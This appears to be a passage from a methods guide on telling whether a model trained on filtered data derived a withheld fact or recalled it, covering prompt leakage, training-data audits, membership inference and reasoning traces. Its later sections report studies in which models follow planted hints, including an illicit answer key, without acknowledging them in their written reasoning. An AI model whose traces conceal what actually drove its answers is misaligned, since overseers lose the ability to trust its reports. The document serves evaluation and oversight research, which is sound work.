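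Search tools can return such a passage to the model without the evaluator noticing. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage: search results that reveal the name of the test or the number of the question, pages that give background about the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. Evaluators of filtered models need a broader definition, because any encyclopedia article on Kepler's laws also reveals the answer. The simplest check is to switch the tools off. If the task requires them, the evaluator can save every search result and page, then discard attempts in which the fact appeared in that material before the model stated it.

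### Worked examples

Evaluators often put a few solved examples in the prompt to show what kind of answer they want. Suppose the question asks how long a planet takes to orbit the Sun at 16 times the Earth's distance, and the examples say 1 year at distance 1, 8 years at distance 4 and 27 years at distance 9. A model can get the answer, 64 years, from the pattern in the examples, where each time is the cube of the square root of the distance. It doesn't need to recall Kepler's law or have any knowledge of gravity.

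Models sometimes fit the examples like this even when they know the law. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 60 tasks from biology, chemistry, economics, geoscience and physics. In one task, the model gets temperature readings from a cooling object and has to work out the surrounding temperature and the cooling rate to predict when the object will reach a given temperature. With no examples, GPT-5.2 nearly always recalled a law and calculated from it.

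The researchers then added ten examples that followed the same law but showed only inputs and final answers. The share of attempts that relied on the law fell by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the subject, and more attempts fitted a pattern to the examples or mixed the two methods. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the attempts from their reasoning traces and agreed with human readers on 96 of 100. The traces may not accurately describe the reasoning behind the answers, but the examples also changed accuracy, which doesn't depend on interpreting the traces.

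In economics, accuracy fell from 88% to 73%. In geoscience it rose from 55% to 69%, although the model hadn't become better at the subject. On a task about sediment settling in water, for instance, it used the right law but subtracted a change in depth that it should have added. The examples let it find the right number by fitting a pattern instead. Three other models' accuracy also fell in economics and rose in geoscience.

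Examples can make a model look more or less knowledgeable than it is. Full solutions give away even more. When the examples worked through the same task step by step, GPT-5.2 scored about 99% in every subject, which Jang and colleagues attributed to copying. The evaluator should first ask the question without examples. If the model answers in the wrong format, examples from an unrelated subject can show it the right one.

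### Wording and stated goals

The words of a question can point to a method without naming it, as "O(N²)" did for Dijkstra's algorithm. To find out how much models depend on such words, Jang and colleagues replaced the scientific vocabulary in their tasks with made-up terms and left the mathematics unchanged. Without examples, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 55–88% across the five subjects to 2.5–14%.

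The researchers conclude that the model recognises which law to use from the vocabulary rather than working it out from the structure of the problem. This conclusion may be too strong, because the vocabulary also contains information that a derivation needs. Someone told only that a "blorp" went from 90 to 70 in five minutes can't tell that it is a hot object cooling in a room. An evaluator should therefore delete words that identify the method or the form of the answer, such as "harmonic law" or "power law" in a question about Kepler, and keep those that state permitted premises, such as the inverse-square law of gravity.

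The stated goal can also give information away. "Find the law that relates a planet's distance to its orbital time" reveals that a single law covers all the planets, which Kepler had to discover. Revealing that a solution exists also gives the model a reason to keep trying after several failures. In July 2026, Scientific American described a prompt that OpenAI had used to obtain a mathematical proof, which included instructions not to dismiss the problem as unsolved and to spend at least eight hours on it. Such encouragement spares the model from having to judge whether the problem is worth pursuing, though it doesn't reveal the proof.

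To check for this, the evaluator can allow "there is no such law" as an answer and include some questions for which it is correct. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) uses a series of prompts for mathematics problems. One states only the problem, another allows "unsolvable" as an answer, and a third adds that the problem is very likely unsolvable. If a model still finds Kepler's law after a similar warning, it did not depend on being told that a law exists.

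Others can repeat these checks only if they have the full prompt. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026 but published the prompts for only ten.

### Feedback after a failed attempt

Feedback can give away a fact piece by piece. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, asked Gemini 3 Flash Preview to write regular expressions, short patterns that specify which strings of characters a program should accept. The model solved 5 of 30 tasks on its first attempt. With up to four attempts, it solved 8 when the feedback was a general request to correct itself, 7 when the feedback gave only the number of failed tests, and 27 when the feedback included strings that the pattern had wrongly accepted or rejected.

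Each of those strings reveals part of the correct pattern, so the 27 successes are weak evidence of what the model could have worked out alone. Some of the solutions were also wrong. In a longer run, the model passed the original tests on all 30 tasks, but further tests found errors that it failed to fix in seven of its patterns.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls correction with details from hidden tests "privileged supervision" and recommends giving a model such details only if it would receive similar feedback in real use. In a test of derivation, explaining which step was wrong also supplies part of the derivation. In one setup in *Feedback Friction* (2025), a model that has seen the correct answer gives this kind of explanation without stating the answer.

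Telling the model only whether it was right gives away much less. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), this raised the accuracy of five models by 1.1 to 7.4 points compared with letting them review their own answers unaided. But even pass-or-fail feedback makes a four-option question unreliable, because a model guessing at random without repeating rejected options has a 50% chance of being right by its second guess and 75% by its third. Evaluators should allow only one attempt at multiple-choice questions and, for written answers, report the first attempt separately.

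### A procedure for checking a prompt

The checks work best in a fixed order, with the same model and settings throughout and several attempts at each step.

1. Remove the question and show only the options. If the filtered model beats chance, rewrite or discard the questions responsible.
2. Restore the question and remove the options, so that the model has to write its own answer. For a model that can't answer in sentences, use the cloze format.
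3. Remove the examples, the search tools, and any words that name the method or promise a solution. The success rate on this bare question is the baseline.
4. Add hints one level at a time, and record the success rate at each level.
5. If the test allows several attempts, limit the feedback to pass or fail.

For Kepler's law, the first hint could be that gravity matters, the second to consider a circular orbit, and the third that gravity supplies the acceleration that keeps the planet on the circle. The last hint could give the algebra up to the line before the result. If the model succeeds only with the last hint, it has shown that it can finish a calculation, but not that it could have found the derivation.

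van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, used a finer scale for mathematics and general knowledge questions. They took a written solution, removed the final answer and showed the model the first 10%, 20% and so on. Average accuracy rose smoothly, even for models that scored near zero without help, but most of the improvement came only after the model had seen most of the solution.

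Results on single problems are less predictable. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that for 68 to 75% of problems, a model that succeeded after seeing some of the solution could fail after seeing more of it. One success at a given level therefore doesn't show that the model needed exactly that much help. The hints also must not favour a particular option, because models often follow such suggestions. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that they changed their answers 20 to 45% of the time on average, depending on the model.

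A hint may remind the model of a law it already knows, so a correct answer after a hint doesn't prove that the model derived it. To check, the evaluator can give the same hints with the altered law of gravity, where the right answer is 16 and a model recalling Kepler's law would answer 8. If the hints also help the model answer a control question, such as what year the law was published, they contain more than the premises.

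## Searching the training data for the fact

Once the evaluator has ruled out the prompt, the next possibility is that the filter missed a document containing the fact. A developer who kept the training data can search it for exact wording, which takes little compute, then search by meaning, and then examine the text added after the filter ran. An outsider without the data has to judge from the model's behaviour, which is much weaker evidence.

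### Matching runs of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Developers use n-grams mainly to keep benchmark questions out of training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the K2 Team did this for a family of six language models with published training data. The team split the questions of 208 benchmarks into runs of eight tokens and searched every training document for each run. When a document contained one, the program extended the match token by token and scored the total overlap, giving rare phrases more weight than common ones. The team then deleted the documents that scored 0.85 or higher against any of the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results.

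The scan removed 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches. About 172,000 of the matches scored at least 0.95, so most were near-exact copies. The K2 Team acknowledges that the scan can't find paraphrased or translated questions. The reported contamination rates, at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset, therefore cover only near-copies.

An evaluator looking for a withheld fact should search for statements of the fact as well as for the test question. For Kepler's third law, the search list might include "the square of the orbital period is proportional to the cube of", the formula T² ∝ r³ and the older name "harmonic law". These would find the law in most textbooks but miss a hobbyist's advice to "take the length of the planet's year, square it, and the cube root gives you the distance", or a table of planets with a column showing that T²/r³ is always the same. Shorter phrases catch more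 statements of the law but also produce more false matches. For example, "the cube of the distance" also appears in explanations of the tides.

### Searching by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

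cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The evaluator embeds several statements of the withheld fact, embeds every passage in the training data, and ranks the passages by similarity. A person or a model then has to read the top results, because a high score may only mean that two texts share a subject. A biography of Kepler could score higher than a piece of code that applies his law.

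Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough public search of this kind for *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They embedded a random 1% of the pretraining text and all of the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, another model with published training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They then looked for semantic duplicates of test items from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (competitive programming problems), MuSR (murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). They count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

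For the two programming benchmarks, Gemini 3 Flash judged 100 candidate duplicates per test item from each of five datasets, all from the most similar 0.1%. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the ones Flash accepted. Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 76% of the CodeForces problems. The researchers found none for MuSR. For ZebraLogic, they found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

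They then applied the decontamination methods that developers have published to the duplicates they had found. This is the share that each method removed:

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's: matching strings of 50 characters | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's: matching 13-grams | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
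| All the methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

On 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the first judge missed 30% of the CodeForces duplicates in which one task contained the other, and it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. The researchers call their figures lower bounds because of the misses. But false alarms matter more than usual here, because one accepted candidate is enough to mark an item as contaminated. At a rate of 5.5%, a judge would wrongly accept at least one of 100 unrelated candidates almost every time, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on the second check. The MBPP figure is more reliable, since the closest match was a duplicate for 90% of the exercises. For CodeForces this was 28%, so an evaluator who read only the top result would miss many duplicates.

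### What training on semantic duplicates does

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured whether such duplicates help a model. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half, and tested it on both. On MuSR, accuracy rose from 66% to 86–88% on both halves, about as much as with exact copies. On MBPP, it rose by 9 points on the half with duplicates and by 7 on the other. Rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles didn't help, and some versions lowered accuracy. Training on texts that were only similar to the MuSR puzzles made almost no difference, so similar subject matter doesn't explain the gains.

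A second experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates per puzzle. The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP exercise, so they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four rewrites of each of 125 murder mystery puzzles. Compared with training on clean data, this raised the accuracy of three models by 13 to 17 points on those puzzles and by 10 to 11 points on the 125 puzzles without duplicates. For Olmo 3, about half of the gain on the puzzles without duplicates came from the clean model getting worse during training. The number of duplicates was realistic for each puzzle but not for the training set as a whole, because duplicates made up 5% of it.

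The researchers use "shallow generalization" to describe gains that extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. This complicates an audit that checks one question at a time, because a question may have no duplicate in the training data and still be easier for a model that trained on other questions from the same benchmark. The effect should be weaker for single facts than for puzzles. Practice on murder mysteries teaches a model how to solve others, but knowing when Kepler published his first two laws doesn't help a model work out when he published the third.

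### Text that entered after the filter

Filters usually run on web pages, but the worst contamination in Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon was in other data. Olmo 3's copied puzzles were in its reinforcement learning data, and K2-Horizon's highest match rate was in fine-tuning data that the team had turned into pretraining text. An evaluator should therefore search every dataset from every stage of training.

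Text written by other models needs particular attention. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote much of that. The K2 Team collected about six million questions, retrieved eight documents for each from its own corpus, and had GPT-OSS-120B write new texts based on them, which produced 1.1 billion documents. The team also had the model turn solved maths problems into study guides that teach "the concepts and methods used".

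If a developer deletes every statement of Kepler's law from the web pages and then runs a procedure like this with an unfiltered teacher, a model that can still state the law, the teacher could turn a permitted exercise about Jupiter's moons into a study guide that states it. The developer would have to filter the teacher's output as well. As a quick precaution, the developer can list every model that generated training text and ask each one the withheld question. Any model that answers correctly is a possible source.

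Translating training data also copies any page that the filter missed. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 155 million English web pages into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens of training text. They released it without removing benchmark questions because they judged the risk low. If one English page on Kepler's law slips through, it can become 36 more pages that a search for English phrases won't find. Filtering before translation avoids this, and a later evaluator can translate the search phrases or use embeddings that work across languages.

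### Tracing an answer back to documents

An evaluator can also start from the model's answer. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's Olmo models. It finds long, unusual stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the complete training data and links each one to the documents that contain it. If a filtered model writes that "the squares of the periodic times are as the cubes of the mean distances", a match might lead to a nineteenth-century astronomy primer that the filter missed because of its old-fashioned vocabulary.

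A match shows that the wording was available to the model, but it doesn't show that the matching document caused the answer. The absence of a match is even weaker evidence, because models usually rephrase what they have learned. Searching by meaning would help find sources that a model has reworded. The K2 Team built a search engine over 994 million of its documents to find source material for synthetic text, and researchers could search the same index using a model's answer as the query. But the index holds only about half a trillion tokens, a small part of the 22 trillion that most of the models trained on.

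### How many documents a filter leaves

Even a good filter can leave a lot of text. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the labelled documents it was meant to remove. At that rate, if 100,000 documents discuss a subject, 2,000 remain after filtering. The real number may be higher, because people label documents that are recognisably about the subject, and a filter is most likely to miss the ones that aren't. Filtering by date can also miss documents that carry the wrong date.

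A filter that misses 2% of the documents stating a fact can remove an obscure fact completely but leave a famous one in hundreds of places. If 10,000 of the original documents stated Kepler's law, about 200 would survive. If only 50 gave the year he published it, one would survive on average, and there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none would. That probability assumes that the filter misses each document independently, but in practice one overlooked website may contain dozens of statements in the same style.

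Searching a sample of the training data gives only a loose upper limit on how many documents state the fact. If n documents state it, a random 1% of the corpus contains none of them with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 300. An evaluator who searches a random 1% of the data perfectly and finds nothing can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 300 documents in the corpus state the fact.

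### How many exposures recall needs

Three hundred documents containing a fact may be plenty for a model to learn it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts into the pretraining data of models with 360 million parameters. The models' accuracy on these facts rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

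These numbers don't carry over directly to other models. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data between 0 and 256 times, and trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They found that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, so the same number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus. Models could also forget a text they saw only early in training, so a stray document in the last stage of training is more worrying than one at the start.

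Larger models need fewer exposures. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and accurate. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality. In a simpler straight-line fit, quality rose by about 0.22 for every tenfold increase in size within the Llama family, and by 0.08 for every tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic.

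Taken at face value, this result means that a model ten times as large could recall topics several hundred times rarer equally well. That probably overstates the advantage of size, because a topic with more papers also has more separate facts to learn, so S is a poor measure of how often a model saw any one fact. But the advantage of larger models on rare topics is clear enough to matter for filtering, because a filter that leaves too few documents for a small test model to learn from may leave enough for the large model that the developer releases.

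Fine-tuning can cause memorization with far fewer copies. The lowest recent figures come from models that forecast series of numbers, such as electricity demand. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) reports that exact copies left detectable traces after 8 to 10 exposures. The researchers planted these copies in a small corpus for continued training, where the copies made up 19% of the data. They warn that this makes memorization easier than in pretraining. It is also unclear how well the result applies to language.

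How a fact is presented in training also affects how well a model can use it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models that trained on the same sentence over and over often gave approximately correct answers but did worse at applying the fact or combining it with others. Models that trained on varied restatements and questions could use it more flexibly. An n-gram search misses varied restatements, so the documents it fails to find may be the ones that teach the model the most.

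### When the corpus is closed

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to use membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in the data. The simplest methods rely on likelihood. A model is trained to predict its training text, so it should give that text a higher probability than text it wasn't trained on. The usual measure is the average negative log probability per token, which is the cloze score with its sign reversed, calculated for a whole text instead of an answer. A low value is taken as a sign that the model was trained on the text. A variant called Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens, often the bottom 20%, because every model predicts common words easily.

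Some text is easy to predict even if the model hasn't read it. A model that knows physics could assign a high probability to a plain statement of Kepler's law without having read the law stated anywhere. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, try to correct for this by subtracting a multiple of the model's uncertainty about each next token. A token then counts as stronger evidence if the model predicted it well where many continuations were plausible. The method improved average detection by up to 3.5%, but it can't distinguish a sentence the model has read from one it could have worked out.

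The gap in likelihood between material inside and outside the training data can look large. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) compared questions about papers in Olmo's training data with 97 samples from papers published in 2025, after that data was collected. The average surprise was 0.24 for the first group and 3.88 for the second, or typical token probabilities of about 79% and 2%. The Min-K% scores were 0.73 and 0.47, respectively.

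Much of this gap may have other causes. The newer papers contain newer terms and ideas, which would be harder for the model to predict even if it had memorised nothing. The researchers had also checked their questions with Olmo 3 and discarded claims for which it gave too few good answers, so the first group favoured material the model handled well. They acknowledge that the comparison can't fully separate memorisation from generalisation.

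### Comparison with reference models

A stronger method compares the model with others that did and didn't train on the text. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, trains many such reference models on random halves of a dataset. For a text x, it then calculates

LiRA(x) = p(the model's surprise at x, if it trained on x) / p(the same surprise, if it did not),

using the reference models to estimate both probabilities. This corrects for texts that are easy to predict, because the models that never saw them find them easy too.

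Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested LiRA on an unusually large scale. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 reference models for each attack. They measured success by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect attack would give 1.

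After one pass through a dataset of the recommended size, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. Ten passes through the same data raised it to 0.797 for a model with 140 million parameters, so a text that the developer repeated often is easier to detect. Few evaluators could afford the attack on a current model, since even one reference model would cost about as much to train as the original.

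Outsiders who can see only a model's written output have less evidence. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) gave models the beginning of a document, sampled several continuations and measured how much of the real ending the continuations reproduced. On Wikipedia passages, this method reached an AUC of 0.64 for GPT-3.5. It worked less well on newer models such as GPT-4o.

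### Why a positive result proves little

Suppose an evaluator has a list of web pages that state Kepler's law, and the filter let 2% of such pages through. A membership test correctly flags 10% of the pages that were in the training data and wrongly flags 5% of those that weren't. For a page that the test flags, the probability that the model trained on it is

(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.039,

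or about 4%. Out of 1,000 pages, the test would flag 2 of the 20 that got through and 49 of the 980 that didn't.

Results from Hayes and colleagues imply a similar figure. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA flagged most strongly for one model, 713 were in the training data. But half of all the candidates were in the training data. If only 2% had been, flags with the same error rates would have been right about 5% of the time.

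Counting flags across many pages doesn't fix the test. A perfect filter would produce about 50 flags per 1,000 pages and the leaky one about 51, but chance alone moves the count by about 7 in either direction. A single flag would be convincing only if the false positive rate were far lower. At 0.1% instead of 5%, the 4% would rise to 67%.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that nobody can measure the false-positive rate properly. That would require models similar to the one under test but known not to have trained on the text, and outsiders can neither inspect the training data nor retrain a large model. Using newer texts instead brings back the problem with the 2025 papers.

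They propose three sounder kinds of evidence: watermarks, planted texts called canaries, and training text extracted from the model. Canaries suit developers who filter their training data. Before filtering, the developer could write 1,000 versions of a page on Kepler's law, each with a different random number, and add one to the raw data. If the finished model assigns that number a higher probability than any of the other 999, the page almost certainly got through the filter, because a model that had never seen it would rank it first only one time in 1,000.

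Proof that a model was trained on a text doesn't show that it can recall the contents. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that LiRA had correctly flagged as training data. They calculated that even the easiest would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens. A model may remember a fact without remembering the wording, but a correct flag doesn't show that it does.

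### What a clean audit allows the evaluator to conclude

A search that finds no statement of the fact is better evidence that the data contains none if the search can find most statements that are there. The evaluator can measure what share it finds by having someone else write 100 restatements of the fact, including translations, code and tables, and hide them in a copy of the training data. Suppose the search finds 80 of them and no real ones. If real statements are equally easy to find, the chance of missing three of them is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the data probably contains two at most. The same search on a 1% sample would have about a 5% chance of missing 370 statements, so the data could contain that many. That could explain a model that answers reliably, whereas two statements in trillions of tokens of pretraining text are unlikely to.

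Finding a few documents relevant to a fact in a model's training data doesn't prove that the model recalled it, and finding none doesn't completely rule that out. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers found the documents relevant to a fact, by shared terms or with a search engine, and added or removed them during pretraining. Removing them generally made models less likely to learn the fact but didn't always prevent it, and adding them didn't always teach it.

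If an audit of every stage of training has a measured detection rate and finds no trace of the fact, the evaluator can say that recall is unlikely. This does not show that the model derived the fact, because the prompt may have leaked it or the model may have guessed it, and a search of the training data would detect neither. An n-gram scan of just the web pages that finds nothing shows only that those pages contain no near-copies of the phrases on the search list.

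## What a written derivation does and does not show

When the prompt checks and the data audit find no sign of the withheld fact, an evaluator will naturally turn to the reasoning trace. Suppose the evaluator asks the filtered model how long a planet takes to orbit the Sun at four times the Earth's distance. In its trace, the model works from gravity and circular motion to T² ∝ r³ and answers 8 years. Every line is correct, but correct steps alone don't show that the model derived Kepler's law rather than recalled it.

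A model derived the law by the steps it wrote only if those steps are valid and produced its answer. Anyone who knows the physics can check on paper whether the steps are valid. The text alone can't show whether they produced the answer, because a model that remembered the law, or found it in the prompt, could write the same lines.

### The hint experiment

Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a cause and checking whether the model reports it:

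1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Count how often the model acknowledges the hint in its trace.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges hints that changed their answers, for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

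Both of those models are now old. *Lie to Me* repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, always hinting at a randomly chosen wrong option. The written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified 69.7% of those traces as acknowledging that the model relied on the hint. The rate was 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, 84.9% for GPT-OSS-120B, 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B and 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash. Size made little difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B, had rates of 81.0% and 56.3%.

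The type of hint and the method of judging also mattered. The last column below comes from a keyword search, with a panel of three other models deciding the unclear cases.

| What the hint claimed | Changed answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
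| A professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This option comes from an answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods give the most different results for the professor's belief. The keyword search counted any mention of it, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the trace depended on it. Models probably often mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as their own conclusion.

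DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its 2025 result. More explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment could all have contributed. In another replication, an older and a newer Claude model judged the same traces, and the older one found far fewer acknowledgments. These percentages are therefore rough, and comparisons between models are safer when the same judge has read all the traces.

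The explanation in the final answer is much less informative than the trace. By a keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of traces but in only 28.6% of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its final answers.

### What this means for prompt leakage

Prompt leakage is the same situation, except that the hint is accidental. An answer option or a search result reveals the fact, and the evaluator wants to know whether a trace that doesn't mention it suggests the model didn't use it.

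It is somewhat reassuring. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a correct answer came from a leak, and that the model never credits a leak it didn't use. If it acknowledges the leaks it does use 69.7% of the time, the chance of a leak after reading a trace that mentions none is

(0.30 × 0.303) / (0.30 × 0.303 + 0.70) ≈ 0.11.

With the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the chance would fall to 4%. With the rate for Seed-1.6-Flash, it would still be 21%.

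Real leaks may be harder to spot than these figures suggest, because a leaked fact is true and the hints in the experiment were false. A model that follows a false hint has to argue for a wrong answer, which tends to leave visible errors. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B got an algebra problem wrong on its own but, when given a hint towards the right option, wrote a coherent derivation of that option and never mentioned the hint. In a replication with thirty models, all acknowledged correct hints less often than incorrect ones. The gap remained after the researchers dropped questions that the models sometimes solved without a hint.

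Leaks also tend to be less direct than a sentence naming the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's views, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative, and then asked for an opinion. The information came from the user's message or a tool, as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. When an answer matched the user's views, the researchers checked whether the model's trace said it was tailoring the answer. All 15 models disclosed this less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and less often when they had to infer the user's views. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages for only seven of them.

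These results are weaker evidence than they look. Only 43 to 58% of the answers matched the user's views, and each issue had just two sides, so many of the matches may have been coincidences, with no influence for the model to report. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a model will mention a leak from a search tool as readily as a leak in the question. It is better to measure this for the model under test by planting harmless answers in search results and counting how often the model mentions them.

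### Can a trace be faithful without mentioning the hint?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint experiment counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A trace is a short description of a large computation, so it has to leave things out. It may omit the hint and still describe other reasoning that contributed to the answer.

In the hint experiment on three small models, at least 80% of the changed answers came without any mention of the hint. The same traces were then tested by editing them or by making the model unlearn single steps. By these tests, many of the traces affected the answer, more than half of them for some models. The hint also changed the answer partly through what the model wrote, even when the text never mentioned the hint.

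Their other argument rests on repeated sampling. The researchers drew 128 traces for each question. If n of them switch to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor's hint and 16 traces, this reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B, though it stayed below 50% for the other two models. With hints in attached data or marked by black squares, extra traces hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness: the professor's hint shapes the reasoning every time, and the model only sometimes writes it down.

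The sampling result doesn't establish that. A model that mentioned the hint in a random 13% of its traces would do so at least once in 16 attempts 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), whatever was happening in the other traces. The flat results for the other hints could occur simply because models mention them very rarely. The judge model was also poor at detecting mentions. It found 31% of those the researchers found by hand, and only 36% of those it reported were real. The editing and unlearning results are better evidence because they held up when the researchers kept only traces without any of the hint's words.

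Zaman and Srivastava make a good case that omitting a hint doesn't make the rest of a trace worthless. But this doesn't help much in detecting leaks, which may work partly through the written steps. If an answer option suggests r³ and the model then does the algebra that leads there, the algebra may well have contributed to the answer, and the trace could pass their tests. The evaluator would still be wrong to report that the model derived the law unaided, because the leak may have prompted the derivation.

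Their sampling method is still useful in practice, because an evaluator who reads 16 traces instead of one is much more likely to see the model mention where the answer came from.

### Correct answers after invalid steps

Checking validity also takes care, because a right answer doesn't guarantee that the steps lead to it. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often they don't, using artificial school maths problems that a program can check line by line. One problem asks for the number of organs in a salt marsh with 21 manatees, each of which has 18 ilea and 21 salivary glands. The program checks that each step uses the right quantities, that the model has already defined them, that the arithmetic is correct and that the trace ends with the quantity the question asks for. If a step adds the number of manatees to the number of ilea when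 it should add the number of salivary glands, the total is still right because both numbers are 21, but the step is invalid because it uses the wrong quantity.

The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on valid solutions of up to 15 operations, then gave it longer problems:

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers (out of 4,096) | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
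|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% |

On the longest problems, about half of the invalid traces that ended in correct answers had no formal or arithmetic error. A reader would have noticed what was wrong with those traces only by comparing each step with the problem. Luck explains some of the correct answers, since always answering zero would score about 15%.

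A trace can also help a model without being a derivation. The researchers trained another model on solutions in which they had scrambled the first 30% of the sentences. It learned to write scrambled text, so none of its traces passed the check. It still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no trace.

These models are tiny, so the percentages don't carry over to current ones. But the experiment shows that a faulty step before a correct answer doesn't prove recall. The models reached correct answers after invalid steps on freshly generated problems, so they had no stored answers to recall.

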